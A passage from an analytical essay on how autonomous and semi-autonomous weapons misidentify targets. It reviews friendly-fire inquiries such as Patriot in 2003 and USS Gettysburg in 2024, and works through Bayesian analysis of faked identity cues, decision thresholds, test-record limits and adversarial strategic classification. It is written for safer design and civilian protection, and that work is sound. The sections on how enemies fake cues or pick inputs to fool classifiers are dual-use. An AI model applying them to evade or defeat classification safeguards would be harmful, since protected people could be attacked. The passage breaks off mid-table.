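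The classification software had worked as designed. It compared the aircraft's flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply, with a target profile for anti-radiation missiles, and the descending Tornado matched. The profile was very broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the profile should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

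The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The encrypted code, Mode 4, worked when ground crew checked it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The coalition had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

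The battery also couldn't check Mode 1, a second, unencrypted code that coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment. Its communications gear was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that this made the codes harder to obtain, and it counted their absence as a contributory factor. Having the codes might not have saved this aircraft, though, since a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 along with Mode 4.

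Fuller information about who was flying where would probably have helped more, and so would waiting. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American findings on the same shootdown. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot side.

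The two findings are compatible, but the British one matters more for an autonomous weapon, because a machine that follows its instructions exactly will repeat any mistake in them.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the battery had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. This was a cruder error than the first, because a ballistic missile falls far faster than an F/A-18 flies. The cause probably had more to do with how the system turned radar data into a track than with a loosely defined missile profile. Between the two shootdowns, a US pilot had fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

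The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. Its full report is secret, but in the published summary the panel wrote that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". This surprised nobody, because training exercises had shown the same problem many times. The panel said it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

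Even a rare failure was dangerous because there were so many chances for one to occur. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties and deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, so the panel estimated that the units had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft. With two million encounters, an error rate of one in a million would cause two shootdowns on average. Over the same 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, which meant more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

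The panel's main criticism of Patriot itself was that it ran largely automatically, with operators who had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but not in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel wanted Mode 4 repaired. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of radar tracks between air-defence systems, and more control for the operators.

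Patriot performed very well against its intended targets, and giving operators more control could make it less effective. The panel counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no ballistic missile did any damage. A crew that takes longer over each track will spare more friendly aircraft, but in a bigger attack it may let a missile through. The panel expected future wars to be harder, with aircraft and missiles in the air at once, but it still wanted operators to have more control.

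### The USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

By 2024 the US Navy had moved from Mode 4 to Mode 5, but that did not prevent a similar mistake in the Red Sea.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew of two had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

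The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which they had reason to expect. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking the carrier's strike group that night in response to American air strikes. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

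The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to human factors: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", which means sailors speaking up when a decision looks wrong. Journalists who read the 152-page report found a good deal about equipment too.

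The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors told investigators that the display sometimes showed old data or did not show Mode 5 replies, and that the system sometimes failed to match replies to the radar tracks that the ships share. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the investigators' report, which said the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

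The ship's other sources of information were also working poorly. Link 16, the data link American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had degraded noticeably and went down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

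While the jets were flying back, a new watch took over the ship's combat information centre, where sailors track everything nearby. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. They saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, although investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly.

According to Air Force Times (2025), people on the *Gettysburg* mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, which made this worse. Anyone who believed that would naturally take an unidentified object flying towards the carrier for an attack. The captain had been surprised to learn that evening that commanders had reassigned strike jets to air defence. His ship had taken no part in planning the mission and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

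The first warnings came while the missiles were in flight. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the group had been treating as a cruise missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Since the cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, a faster order could at best have stopped the second. But nobody knew then that the cruiser would fire only two, and more jets were still returning.

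Despite the broken equipment, the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

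The rear admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units so they could change their practices. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. They said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis combat system and had started 15 training initiatives. Many of the conclusions are blacked out in the published version, so outsiders can't judge whether these measures match what the investigators found.

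As far as the public record shows, the weak point was turning a reply into a symbol that a sailor would see and believe, not Mode 5's encryption. Pentagon testers had already had trouble with that step in 2013, when they tried Mode 5 with Aegis and Patriot.

### When people had more to go on

Patriot and the *Gettysburg* crew classified distant objects from radar data, mostly in a hurry. A close look should help, but it has not always been enough to identify a target correctly.

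On 14 April 1994, over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 fighters destroyed a pair of Black Hawk helicopters that belonged to the US Army. None of the 26 people in them survived. The fighter pilots tried to identify the helicopters by eye but mistook them for Mi-24 Hinds, Soviet-designed gunships that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks, mounted on stubby wings, made their outline more like a Hind's. The pilots' electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenges also failed, according to EurAsian Times. The crew of an American AWACS radar aircraft supervising the area had been in contact with the helicopters earlier in the flight. Three members of that crew faced punishment, according to TWZ.

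The pilots' identification depended on a glimpse of the helicopters' shape. The missing IFF reply seemed to agree with what they saw, but it didn't show whose helicopters these were. That apparent agreement would reassure most people, and it would satisfy a weapon whose software required two matching cues.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had misread data that the ship recorded correctly. A commentator told the American Homefront Project (2025), a US public-radio project, that the sailors watching the display thought they were seeing an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The airliner was actually climbing and transmitting a civil code.

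The Navy's inquiry found both facts in the ship's own data. It also found that an operator had reported a military IFF code, which probably came from a different aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. A genuine reply can therefore mislead if the receiver attaches it to the wrong target. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the ship's large displays show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

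Attackers have misread other cues in the same way. On 17 February 1991, during the Gulf War, three American Apache helicopters went to look for enemy vehicles that ground troops had reported. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the battalion commander leading them read the wrong grid coordinate on his navigation system. The wrong coordinate placed two vehicles exactly where one of the enemy sightings had been, and the ground commander relied on that location. The vehicles were an American Bradley and an M113, both armoured troop carriers.

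The helicopter crews' mistake was probably relying on the vehicles' location to identify them as hostile, more than misjudging their shape. An autonomous weapon allowed to attack anything resembling an armoured vehicle inside a set area relies on location in the same way, and a wrong coordinate at launch would have the same effect.

On 17 April 2002 in Afghanistan, an American F-16 pilot saw gunfire from Canadian soldiers training with live ammunition at night, mistook it for an attack and bombed them, killing four and injuring eight. Kozaryn (2002), in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, reports that a coalition board blamed a lack of flight discipline by the two F-16 pilots, which led to a breach of the rules of engagement. The board also found that failures in their chain of command contributed. A sensor could have located the gunfire perfectly without showing that the soldiers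 were training.

### Two cases from 2026

The war between the United States and Iran has produced two more cases, and neither has a published investigation yet.

On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM also said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident.

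The incident first looked like another failure of a ground-based missile system. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed reports in the Wall Street Journal and elsewhere that the shooter was a Kuwaiti fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* added that a single jet may have fired all three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Neither government had confirmed which weapon was involved when Air Data News covered the case. If the reports are right, a human pilot made the same mistake three times, and the public still doesn't know what he saw, whether he sent an IFF challenge, or what reply he received.

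The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged by early October, most of them drones. Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es listed as total losses.

In the second case, which is only days old, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. Two days later, CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Before the jet went down, Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area.

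CENTCOM did not identify the other aircraft. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the leading theory was that it was a second F-16, and Iran's armed forces gave the same explanation. According to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026), it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Until the full investigation now under way is finished, the case is evidence that American aircraft can still misidentify each other, but it doesn't explain why.

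### Recurring causes

The most common error is treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. It contributed to the loss of the Tornado, the Black Hawks and the Super Hornet. In each case the shooters had other evidence, but it was weak: a descent, a silhouette, a contact heading for the carrier. Had the aircraft replied, firing would have been much harder to justify.

The people relying on a cue often did not know it had stopped working. The Tornado's crew had no warning that their transponder was dead, and the *Gettysburg*'s new watch believed their IFF was working. An autonomous weapon would need to distinguish a missing reply from one its receiver may have failed to pick up. It could do this by repeatedly challenging aircraft already known to be friendly. If they all seem silent too, the fault is probably in the receiver, and the weapon should stop drawing conclusions from silence. This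 check would have exposed some of the *Gettysburg*'s faults, but not the Tornado's dead transponder.

In most of these cases, somebody on the same side had the information to identify the target as friendly. Patriot's wider command had planned the Tornado's return, the AWACS crew had spoken to the Black Hawks, and aircraft carriers keep track of their own jets. That information didn't reach the person about to fire, or reached them in a form they didn't notice. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone", and an autonomous weapon is even more isolated if the enemy has jammed its data link.

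Friendly aircraft returning home look a lot like attacking aircraft. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, near a Patriot battery, and the Super Hornets were approaching the ship that the *Gettysburg* was there to protect. Speed and direction are therefore poor evidence of identity where air defences are densest. The Defense Science Board's safe corridors would help because friendly pilots could deliberately follow them to show who they are, but an enemy who learned where the corridors were could use them too.

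Expectation also contributed to these errors. Nearly all the shooters were in combat or had just been under attack, and they interpreted ambiguous evidence as more enemy activity. Software doesn't get frightened, but designers can build the same expectation into it. Patriot's missile profile was so broad that the system mistook the Tornado for a missile, roughly as a nervous operator might have, and it would have done so even if there had been no recent attacks.

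One wrong identification often leads to another within minutes. The F-15s shot down both Black Hawks, the *Gettysburg* fired at two jets and targeted a third, and three F-15Es went down over Kuwait. These errors are not independent, because friendly aircraft tend to fly together and whatever makes one look hostile is likely to affect the next. A pilot or captain may notice after the first shot that something is wrong. A group of identical munitions with the same profile would all make the same mistake, and there might be no voice circuit over which to correct it.

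Time pressure explains only some of these incidents, and extra time helps only if someone uses it to get a different kind of evidence. The Patriot crew had a minute, and for them time pressure was decisive. But the Navy's investigators thought the *Gettysburg* and the rest of the strike group had enough time, and the F-15 pilots in 1994 had time to fly past and look.

### What these cases leave out

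In every case except Flight 655, the victims belonged to the attacker's own or allied forces, so the record is a poor guide to how often weapons would hit civilians. The measures the inquiries recommend, such as repairing IFF and sharing tracks, would not protect a family in a car.

Investigators also learn far more when the victims are on the attacker's own side. The RAF board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both British and American personnel, and the US Army cooperated fully. After an attack on civilians in enemy territory, the attacker may have only its own video and no list of who was there, so it may never find out that it made a mistake. Flight 655 is an exception partly because an airliner has a flight number and a passenger list.

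Even for friends, calculating an error rate from these cases requires knowing how many correct decisions to compare them with. Patriot's rate varies greatly with the comparison used. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000, but many of those flights never came near a battery. That figure is closer to a friendly pilot's risk on each flight. In the Defense Science Board's public summary, two of the eleven targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft, or nearly one in five, which is closer to the chance that a Patriot launch was a mistake. Neither figure is a good estimate for another war with different air traffic.

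Near misses would help fill the gap, but they rarely become public. The third Super Hornet that the *Gettysburg* targeted appears in the record because the ship had hit the first. False protected errors are even harder to find in friendly-fire investigations, which have no reason to examine an enemy missile that got through after a crew labelled it friendly. A designer who learned only from fratricide would therefore make weapons less ready to fire, without knowing how many enemy attacks that would let through.

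The inquiries vary in quality. After a fratricide in the 1991 Gulf War, in which American troops fired on their own army's engineers, the GAO found that the Army's first investigating officer had not investigated thoroughly. Neither of the two officers who looked into it tried to resolve conflicting accounts of warning shots and return fire. The forces involved also choose what to publish, as with the secret Patriot report and the blacked-out findings on the *Gettysburg*.

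Finally, these cases can't settle whether a machine would identify targets better than people, because most of them involve both. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile, and a trained crew accepted the classification. Without the crew, the system would still have fired, perhaps sooner. On the *Vincennes*, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right, so software that acted only on the recorded data might have spared the plane. But that software would also have needed a rule for the stray military code, and Flight 655's survival would have depended on how the designers wrote it.

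## How deception changes the odds of a correct identification

To estimate how often a weapon will be wrong, you need to know how common real targets are among everything it encounters, how often those targets show a particular cue, and how often non-targets show it. Spoofing changes how often both targets and non-targets show the cue.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 friendly sorties and nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. If a warning system had recognised 99% of those missiles and mislabelled only 0.1% of the friendly flights as missiles, it would have raised about 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones over the whole war, so only about 18% of its alarms would have been real. These two rates are illustrations, not measurements of Patriot.

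The share of real targets in the population is the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) treats the same problem in mass screening. If a system screens n people of whom r are targets, and flags a share s of the targets and a share q of everyone else, the fraction of its flags that are false is

$$\frac{(n-r)\,q}{r\,s+(n-r)\,q}$$

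The flags become unreliable once the expected number of false ones, about nq, is comparable to the number of correct ones, rs. In the missile example, nq is 41 and rs is 9. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the system could raise only one false alarm in the entire war, or about one per 41,000 flights.

People who build detectors for computer intrusions have known about this problem since Stefan Axelsson published a paper on it in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that the data-mining detectors of that time failed because they could not get below one false alarm in a thousand, and that the field still has no clear idea of how low the rate must be.

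But a monthly average can make an alarm seem less reliable than it is. When one missile and ten friendly aircraft are in range, the same system's alarm is correct about 99% of the time. A crew therefore needs the base rate for the current place and hour, which the enemy partly controls by choosing when to attack. Anyone who launches an autonomous weapon has to guess that rate in advance.

### What a faked cue is still worth

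Bayes' rule describes how a cue should change an estimate. It is simplest with odds, where 9 to 1 means nine civilians for every fighter:

$$\frac{P(\text{civilian}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{fighter}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{civilian})}{P(\text{fighter})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{civilian})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{fighter})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the cue is if the person is a civilian than if they are a fighter. A ratio of 1 means the cue does not change the odds.

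Suppose civilians in a town wear a coloured armband. On a given day, 95% of them have it on, and so do 1% of fighters, by accident. The likelihood ratio is 95. Now suppose 20% of fighters put one on deliberately. The share of fighters with an armband rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 20.8%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.208, or about 4.6. The table applies the same assumptions to a town of 900 civilians and 100 fighters, in which 855 civilians wear the armband.

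| Fighters who fake the armband | Likelihood ratio for "civilian" | Fighters wearing one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1 |
| 1% | 48 | 2 |
| 5% | 16 | 6 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 21 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 41 |

The first few fakers reduce a cue's value the most, and a better camera can't restore it. Even if every civilian wore an armband and no fighter ever wore one by accident, a civilian would be at most five times as likely as a fighter to wear one if a fifth of the fighters faked it. Beyond a certain point, a cue's value depends on how many people fake it and hardly at all on how well a sensor reads it.

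A missing armband is still nearly as informative with faking as without it. Without faking, a fighter is about 20 times more likely than a civilian to lack an armband, and with 20% faking, about 16 times more likely. But if a weapon attacked everyone without an armband, more than a third of its targets would still be civilians (45 civilians and 79 fighters).

The immediate effect of faking is that weapons mistake more combatants for protected people. Civilians suffer from the reaction to it. In the 20% case, almost 98% of the people with armbands are still civilians, but an army that has lost soldiers to the other 2% may set its weapons to ignore armbands. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a human soldier making the same error by disbelieving good evidence that someone is a civilian, perhaps for fear of spoofing.

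Biologists have studied a close parallel in harmless insects that have the warning colours of poisonous ones, so predators leave them alone. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains that this protection weakens as the imitators become more common relative to the poisonous species. Predators then attack more of the poisonous insects as well.

### Two cues, one disguise

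Designers often respond to an unreliable cue by adding another. Suppose that civilians in the same town also carry a white cloth. As with the first cue, 95% of civilians carry it, 20% of fighters carry it to pass as civilians, and 1% of the other fighters happen to carry it. Each cue alone has a likelihood ratio of 4.6. If the two cues were independent among fighters, the software could multiply these ratios to get about 21 for the pair.

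But a fighter who puts on an armband will probably pick up a cloth as well. If the same 20% fake both, then 20.01% of fighters show the pair, against 90.25% of civilians, and the true ratio is about 4.5. Adding the second cue slightly lowers the ratio, because a few civilians have forgotten one of the two. Software that still multiplied the ratios for the two cues would get a result nearly five times too high.

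The result is very different if this disguise cannot supply the second cue. If only 1% of fighters show that cue, by accident, the two cues together have a ratio of about 434.

Designers should therefore count how many separate things an enemy must do to fake an identity, not how many cues the sensors register. A stolen ambulance has the right shape, markings, siren and blue light, but the enemy gets all four by stealing one vehicle. A heat reading adds some evidence to a photograph of a painted truck, but a second camera running the same software adds very little, because whatever fools one camera will usually fool the other.

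Ralston (1999) estimates the benefit of independent evidence in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for the US military's air-defence planners. With four mediocre sensors, a system set to label half of enemy aircraft hostile also labels about 1% of friendly aircraft hostile. Adding three more mediocre sensors cuts that to about 0.2%, provided their errors are unrelated to those of the first four. Ralston chose the sensors' accuracy arbitrarily, so only the direction of the result applies to real equipment.

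Correlation also arises without deception. Ralston notes that a shared data network may pass on an identification that someone else made earlier with the same kind of sensor. When the network agrees with the local sensor, the battery counts the same evidence twice. Military standards allow for this to some extent. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, had a chapter on combining sources that depend on each other. But engineers can measure the correlation between two sensors in peacetime, whereas how often the same fighters will fake two cues depends on what the enemy decides to do.

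### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that the software has estimated the odds correctly. It still needs a rule for when they justify an attack. If it fires, the expected cost is the probability that the target is protected or friendly times the cost of a false hostile. If it holds fire, the expected cost is the probability that the target is hostile times the cost of a false protected. Firing is the cheaper choice when the likelihood ratio for "hostile" exceeds this threshold:

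$$\frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{hostile})}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false hostile}}{\text{cost of a false protected}}$$

Ralston derives a more detailed version for air defence, with four sources of evidence: an IFF challenge, a visual sighting, automatic recognition of the aircraft's type, and the shared network. The IFF challenge has two possible results and the others have three each ("friend", "hostile" or "cannot tell"), which makes 54 combinations. Each combination has its own likelihood ratio, and the system gives each one of five labels ranging from "friend" to "hostile", of which only "hostile" normally leads to an attack.

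If 90% of the aircraft are friendly, the odds that one is friendly are 9 to 1. Ralston's assumed penalties for misidentification contribute another factor of 9, so the threshold is 81. Only two of the 54 combinations reach it. In both, the aircraft gives no IFF reply, the observer and the recognition software both report an enemy, and the network doesn't report a friend. This rule mislabels only 0.06% of friendly aircraft as hostile, but it also identifies only 13% of enemy aircraft as hostile. Most of the remaining enemy aircraft get the next label down, "unknown, assume enemy".

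If 99% of the aircraft are friendly, as they might be after several days of a successful air campaign, the threshold rises to 891. The combination of readings that points most strongly to an enemy, out of 54, has a ratio of only 270, so no combination can justify an attack, and never firing minimizes the expected loss. Ralston also considers a severe threat, in which there are as many enemies as friends and missing an enemy is as bad as killing a friend. The same sensor readings then produce many more "hostile" labels.

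The calculation therefore can't determine how cautious a weapon should be until someone specifies how bad each possible outcome would be, and Ralston expects commanders to do that largely by subjective judgement. The model counts neutral and allied aircraft as friends. Extending it to civilians on the ground would mean assigning a number to harm done to them, which could work mathematically and still be illegal under the law of war.

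A cautious threshold for attacking also makes disguise easier. Pike and Burman (2023) tested this in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*. They showed 30 people patterns of blue and yellow pixels and had them attack or skip each one. Some patterns were of a type the participants were supposed to spare, and the rest were close or crude imitations of it. Participants earned a point for attacking an imitation. If they attacked the genuine type, they lost a point, and a wristband gave half of them a mild electric shock and the other half only a vibration.

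The people who risked a shock let cruder imitations escape and took longer to attack patterns that closely resembled the genuine type. The experiment used only coloured rectangles, but the same logic applies on a battlefield. If an army gives more weight to avoiding civilian deaths, as it should, a fighter can escape attack with a less convincing disguise, and more fighters may find it worth trying one.

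### Declining to decide

A weapon doesn't have to classify everything. Ralston considers a system that may wrongly label at most 1% of friends as hostile and 1% of enemies as friendly, and that gives no label when it can't meet both limits. In a calculation with the four sensors, such a system keeps errors this rare by leaving about half of the enemy aircraft and 37% of the friendly ones unlabeled.

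An autonomous weapon that declines to classify a target holds fire, which at that moment has the same effect as labelling the target protected. Abstaining is useful only if a further check follows, such as a look from another angle, a different kind of sensor or a decision by a person. Birds facing unreliable warning colours do something similar. According to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, they may taste an insect to find out whether it is poisonous before they eat it. For Patriot, the US Army chose human decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it no longer uses the system's fully automatic mode because of past fratricide.

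Declining to label an object can be dangerous in combat, because an unidentified missile can still hit its target. It also makes deception easier, because the enemy only has to make a tank unrecognizable, and a tarpaulin may be enough to do that.

### What a clean test record proves

The accuracy figures in such calculations have to come from tests. Suppose that a weapon's software classifies 3,000 civilian vehicles in trials and never labels one hostile. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

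$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains how surgeons use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

Engineers would need about 123,000 error-free trials to show that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 41,000 flights, the standard required in the missile example. If the system makes some errors, they need more trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for that case. If the permitted error rate is 0.1% and the true rate is half that, engineers need at least 7,700 randomly chosen test cases, and more if they want a good chance of passing.

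The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 video frames of one truck are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. Testers must draw the trials at random from the conditions in which the weapon will operate, which requires knowing how common each condition is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges that describing such a distribution seems impossible at first sight. The conditions must also stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which deals with self-driving cars, bases its simplest estimates on finished software in an unchanging environment. A car maker can often come close to that, but an army cannot when its enemy changes tactics every few weeks.

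The guarantee doesn't hold when an enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose that one ordinary scene in 100,000 contains an arrangement of shapes that always makes the software mistake a truck for a tank. A test on 3,000 random scenes has a 97% chance of missing it. The resulting 0.1% bound on the error rate is correct for random scenes, where the arrangement appears only by chance. But an enemy who discovers the arrangement can reproduce it on every truck in a refugee convoy, and the error rate for that convoy is then 100%.

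Keeping the software secret helps, but not enough, because an enemy can send out vehicles with different disguises, see which ones come back, and copy those. Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification, in which people change their own features to get the label they want. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the observation that people will try to do this even when they don't know the classifier.

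The same research also suggests a better test. It assumes that each person can make only certain changes, much as a fighter can hide a rifle but an army can't shrink a tank to the size of a car. Testers can list the changes an enemy could make and have a team playing the enemy try them. An error-free result against that team is stronger evidence of reliability than one on random scenes, but it covers only the tricks the team thought of. For example, the fake-speech detector that did so badly on unfamiliar voice generators would have passed a test with familiar ones.

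### Cues that are costly to fake

If an enemy will fake whatever it easily can, a weapon should rely on cues that are hard to fake. Signalling theory offers a way to find such cues. Economists and biologists developed it to explain why anyone believes a party that could gain by lying.

An honest signal can place no burden on its sender, or even benefit them, as Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) show mathematically in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. The signal stays honest because a cheat faces a trade-off in which someone of the wrong type would lose more than they gained by sending it. This contradicts a popular version of signalling theory, in which signals are honest because they are a burden to send, as a peacock's tail is.

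An experiment with 196 students in Budapest supports this. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), some players had a secret type, "high" or "low", and chose one of two symbols to send to a partner. The partner decided whether to hand over a reward, and earned money only for rewarding high types and refusing low ones. When both symbols cost the same, 49% of signals were honest, which is no better than chance. When one symbol cost more, by the same amount for everyone, 56% were honest. When the extra cost was much larger for low types than for high types, 71% were honest. The amount high types had to pay made no significant difference.

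Even under the best conditions, the partners made the right decision only 58% of the time, so a well-designed signal does not guarantee good judgements. But the experiment indicates that a cue should be easy for a civilian, a medic or a surrendering soldier to give, and hard for a fighter who is pretending to be one.

A signal is better evidence when an impostor would find it harder to give, or would lose more by giving it, than an honest person. White coats and armbands are weak evidence because a fighter can wear them as easily as anyone else. A coded identification friend or foe (IFF) reply is strong evidence because it is easy to send with the current key and very hard to send without it. Putting down a weapon and walking slowly into the open is also good evidence of surrender, since someone who really wants to surrender gives up little by it, while an attacker gives up the weapon, cover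 and surprise. A suicide bomber with a hidden vest gives up much less, which is why armies also search people. For vehicles, a month of ordinary deliveries is better evidence than a company logo, because a fighter would have to make deliveries for a month to imitate it.

Making a cue burdensome for honest people has no benefit and can exclude some of them. A wounded man cannot walk 500 metres with his hands up, and a frightened family may not dare to leave its cellar. A weapon that treated this failure as evidence that they were combatants would endanger the people the cue was meant to protect.

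Technology can also, within months, make it easy to produce a signal that used to take effort. The best-measured case comes from the job market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding work on Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools spread, a clearly more tailored application improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the asking price by $26. Employers had good reason to favor these applications, because workers who put in the effort to tailor them were more likely to finish the job. After the tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted success. In a simulation where applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often.

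Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that, on the same website, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% once a writing tool was available. Employers relied on work histories instead. Voices have probably become weaker evidence too, because imitating a particular commander convincingly used to take rare talent and now takes a recording and free software. A likelihood ratio that engineers measured before such a change is out of date.

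Relying on a cue also gives people a reason to fake it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model a decision-maker who knows this. Suppose the right weight on the data is 1 when no one games the system. Once people start gaming it, the data become less informative, and the decision-maker might lower the weight to 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that committing to a still lower weight, say 0.6, is better. People then manipulate less, so the data improve and decisions become more accurate overall, even though each decision seems to ignore some good evidence. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), they also find that higher stakes make a signal reveal more about people's skill at gaming and less about what they are like, and the stakes are very high for people who risk being shot at.

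An army could apply this advice to signs that a target is hostile. If its weapons gave a tank's outline a little less weight than it deserved, the enemy would have less reason to buy inflatable tanks. The same advice is dangerous when applied to protective signs. Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker cares only about average accuracy, so who bears the errors makes no difference. If a weapon gave the red cross less weight than it deserved to discourage impostors, it would mistakenly attack some real ambulances.

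## Limiting targets, places and times, and adding a human check

An army that can't trust identity cues can change how it attacks so that it relies on them less. It can use autonomous weapons only against objects that civilians rarely own, or only in places that civilians have left. It can also limit each use to a few minutes and have a person approve each strike. Each measure works against only some deceptions.

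### Choosing what a weapon may attack

Limiting target types means confining the weapon to classes in which a high share of members are lawful targets at the time of attack. Even if software recognised a class perfectly, its attacks would be lawful only as often as members of that class were lawful targets at that moment. In the farming district described earlier, 40 of the 180 men with rifles were lawful targets, while close to 100% of incoming missiles are.

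| Target | Main cue | How an enemy can fake or hide it | What correct recognition implies about military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Speed and path | Releasing decoys that follow the same path | Almost certain |
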